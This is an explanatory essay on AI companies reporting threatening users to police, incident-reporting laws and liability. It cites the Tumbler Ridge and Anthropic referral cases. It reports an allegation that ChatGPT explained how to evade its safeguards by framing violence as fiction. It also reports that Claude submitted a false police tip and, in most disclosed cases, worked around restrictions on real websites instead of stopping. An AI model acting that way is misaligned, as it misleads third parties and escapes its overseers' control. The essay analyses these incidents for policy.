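On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them pupils, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged descriptions of gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, and the company contacted the Canadian authorities only after the shooting. TechCrunch describes these events in *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community* (April 2026).

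OpenAI handled this well as a case of misuse, up to a point. It detected the danger, had people examine it and banned the account. A ban is a reasonable way to stop someone who needs the model to do harm, such as a fraudster with thousands of emails to write, but it does little to stop someone who can do harm without it, such as a person with a gun.

The decision shows a weakness in thresholds that depend on imminence. Someone who attacks eight months later may not have met OpenAI's standard of an imminent and credible risk when the reviewers read the messages. After a ban, the company may also be unable to see what the person writes as the danger becomes imminent.

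OpenAI has since made its criteria for referrals more flexible and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. More flexible criteria should catch more cases like this one, but they will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

The American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations in September. It claimed that ChatGPT explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If so, the same trick could have made the danger harder for a human reviewer to judge. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points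 out.

The Canadian government said the account raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). British Columbia had been considering legal action since at least July (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Yet California's incident law would not have required a report even if the shooting had happened there, because too few people died and the model had not acted on its own.

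### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic has reported several users since August 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the San Francisco Standard's account of one case, for which the newspaper obtained the police report. On a Friday afternoon, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

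A spokesperson told the Standard that the safeguards process had worked "as intended", but if the threat had been real, the man would have had more than three and a half days to act on it.

The other well-documented case led to an arrest. *‘You are never truly anonymous’: Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to Brinsa's summary of the news coverage, she wrote this early one Saturday and mentioned a new gun the following night. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic contacted law enforcement. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

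Nobody outside Anthropic has a reliable count of these referrals. Brinsa describes two in six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) links to a Tom's Hardware article that counts at least three since August. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), from the small local news site The San Francisco Focal, counts at least nine police reports this year over threats to Anthropic's staff and offices, five of them about Claude conversations.

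### Thresholds, privacy and false alarms

Brinsa accepts that Anthropic had reason to act in both of his cases. He objects that the company has not published who decides, how quickly, or what a message must contain before someone calls the police. Users therefore can't know what will be reported, and outsiders can't check whether the company treats similar threats alike.

A company that judges threats against itself may call the police more readily than it would for a threat against a user's former wife. The San Francisco Focal reports that Anthropic gave the police users' identifying details even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Anthropic's employees do have good reason to take threats seriously. In one incident, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed.

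A published threshold could help an attacker stay just below it. Anthropic could avoid this by keeping its exact criteria private and publishing how many people it reported, how long each report took, and how many reports led to charges or to nothing.

The threshold itself involves a hard choice because real attackers are so rare. Suppose a service has 900 million users a week, as ChatGPT did in February, and one in ten million is preparing an attack. That is 90 people. Suppose another one in 10,000 writes something that merely looks like a threat, in a story, as a joke or in anger. That is 90,000 people. A stricter rule might catch half of the attackers and only 1% of the others:

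| | Report every apparent threat | Report only specific threats |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 90 | 45 |
| Attackers missed | 0 | 45 |
| Other people reported | 90,000 | 900 |
| Reports that concern an attacker | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 21 |

These numbers are invented, but any plausible numbers would show a similar pattern. The police could not properly investigate 90,000 people a week, so the lower threshold might not save all 90 groups of victims. The higher threshold would miss half of the attackers, and more than nine in ten of its reports would still be about someone harmless.

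A false alarm can send armed officers to the door of a person in distress. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man who threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic sent his messages and data to the FBI, and police in South Korea visited him but found no dangerous materials. The search does not prove that he was joking, and the woman arrested in Florida might not have shot anyone.

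Privacy also affects safety. Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she hid from everyone close to her. People like her may write less openly if they expect the police to read their words, and then neither the model nor a reviewer could direct them to help. This objection to calling the police is stronger when people threaten only themselves than when they threaten others. For self-harm, a provider can first offer a crisis line or alert a trusted contact.

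### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). No one had intended the model to contact the police. The police system marked the tip as spam.

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

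These incidents were malfunctions, not misuse, because nobody was using Claude to deceive the police or interfere with a government website. Anthropic had no account to ban, so the fix had to be a change to the model, its permissions or the tests.

Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". Anthropic was using its own model, so it should not have had to deal with a fraudster trying to hide or limits on what its investigators could read. Most likely, nobody was checking for this kind of event. In San Francisco, where classifiers and reviewers were looking for threats from users, the company contacted the police within four days.

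A simple check could have shortened the delay. Software could list every form that a test agent submits to an outside website, and an employee could read the list each day. A company could set a safeguard objective for this check, such as reviewing 99.9% of outside submissions within 24 hours.

Cutting off the live internet is safer because it prevents the action altogether. But tests on imitation websites may miss behaviour that appears only on real ones, which customers' agents will still use. Anthropic will need another way to find that behaviour before its customers do.

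None of the three laws clearly required Anthropic to disclose the false tip, which injured nobody and caused no serious damage. Even if New York's law had been in force and had covered the case, the 72 hours would not have started until Anthropic knew about the tip, so Anthropic would not have missed the deadline by failing to notice the tip for two months.

### Whether outside duties could work like service credits

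A missed uptime target costs a provider money under a formula that both sides agreed in advance. Reporting duties and lawsuits work differently:

| | Service credit | Duty to report | Lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Uptime below a stated figure | A qualifying incident that the company knows about | An injury or a misleading claim that someone can prove |
| Who has to act | The customer | The company | A victim or a government |
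| Cost | A fixed share of the bill | A possible fine for failing to report | Hard to predict |
| Usual timescale | Weeks | Days | Years |

A reporting duty penalizes a company for failing to report an incident, but not for the harm itself. A company that reported 20 deaths to the AI Office on time would have met this duty as fully as one with none to report. The duty could still change staff's daily work, because someone has to watch for incidents, preserve the evidence and decide when the deadline starts. DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline.

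Lawsuits can make a company pay for the harm itself. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), summarises their allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

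If the states win, managers will have a financial reason to ask for the rate of harm as well as the uptime. But a company accused of exaggerating its safety could also make fewer safety claims without changing the product. And a judgment several years from now will have little influence on a team deciding whether to release a model this week.

Congress could act sooner on the harm itself. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

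- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The power to block a model is the closest of these to an error budget, because it can stop a release even if the product team objects. Approval before launch would help less against a jailbreak that spreads six weeks later. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems to fit malfunctions such as the false tip better than misuse, because a fraudster intends what he makes the model do. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

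None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But DWT warns that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets under an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

The main counter-argument is that liability discourages companies from looking for harm, and the cases against OpenAI give it some support. The Raine family's complaint relies on hundreds of messages that OpenAI's own software had flagged, and the Tumbler Ridge families rely on the flag on the shooter's account. If OpenAI had not had such software, the plaintiffs would have had less evidence to cite.

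Suppose a weakness in a chatbot seriously harms 20 people a year, and one victim in five sues. If the company never looks for the harm, it pays $5 million in each of four cases, or $20 million. If it looks, it finds the weakness and prevents half of the harm, so only two people sue. But its records are now evidence that it knew of the danger, and each case costs $15 million, which raises the total to $30 million.

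The result depends on how courts treat ignorance. If they decide that a company of this size should have looked, and award $15 million in every case, never looking costs $60 million, more than looking would. Liability therefore works best together with a duty to monitor, such as the one in the EU code.

Lawmakers have also tried to make reporting less risky. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although that alone would not keep the facts out of a lawsuit. The EU code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

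California also bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they reasonably report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. These protections have the same high threshold as the reporting duty. An employee who discovered that a chatbot had contributed to ten suicides would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.
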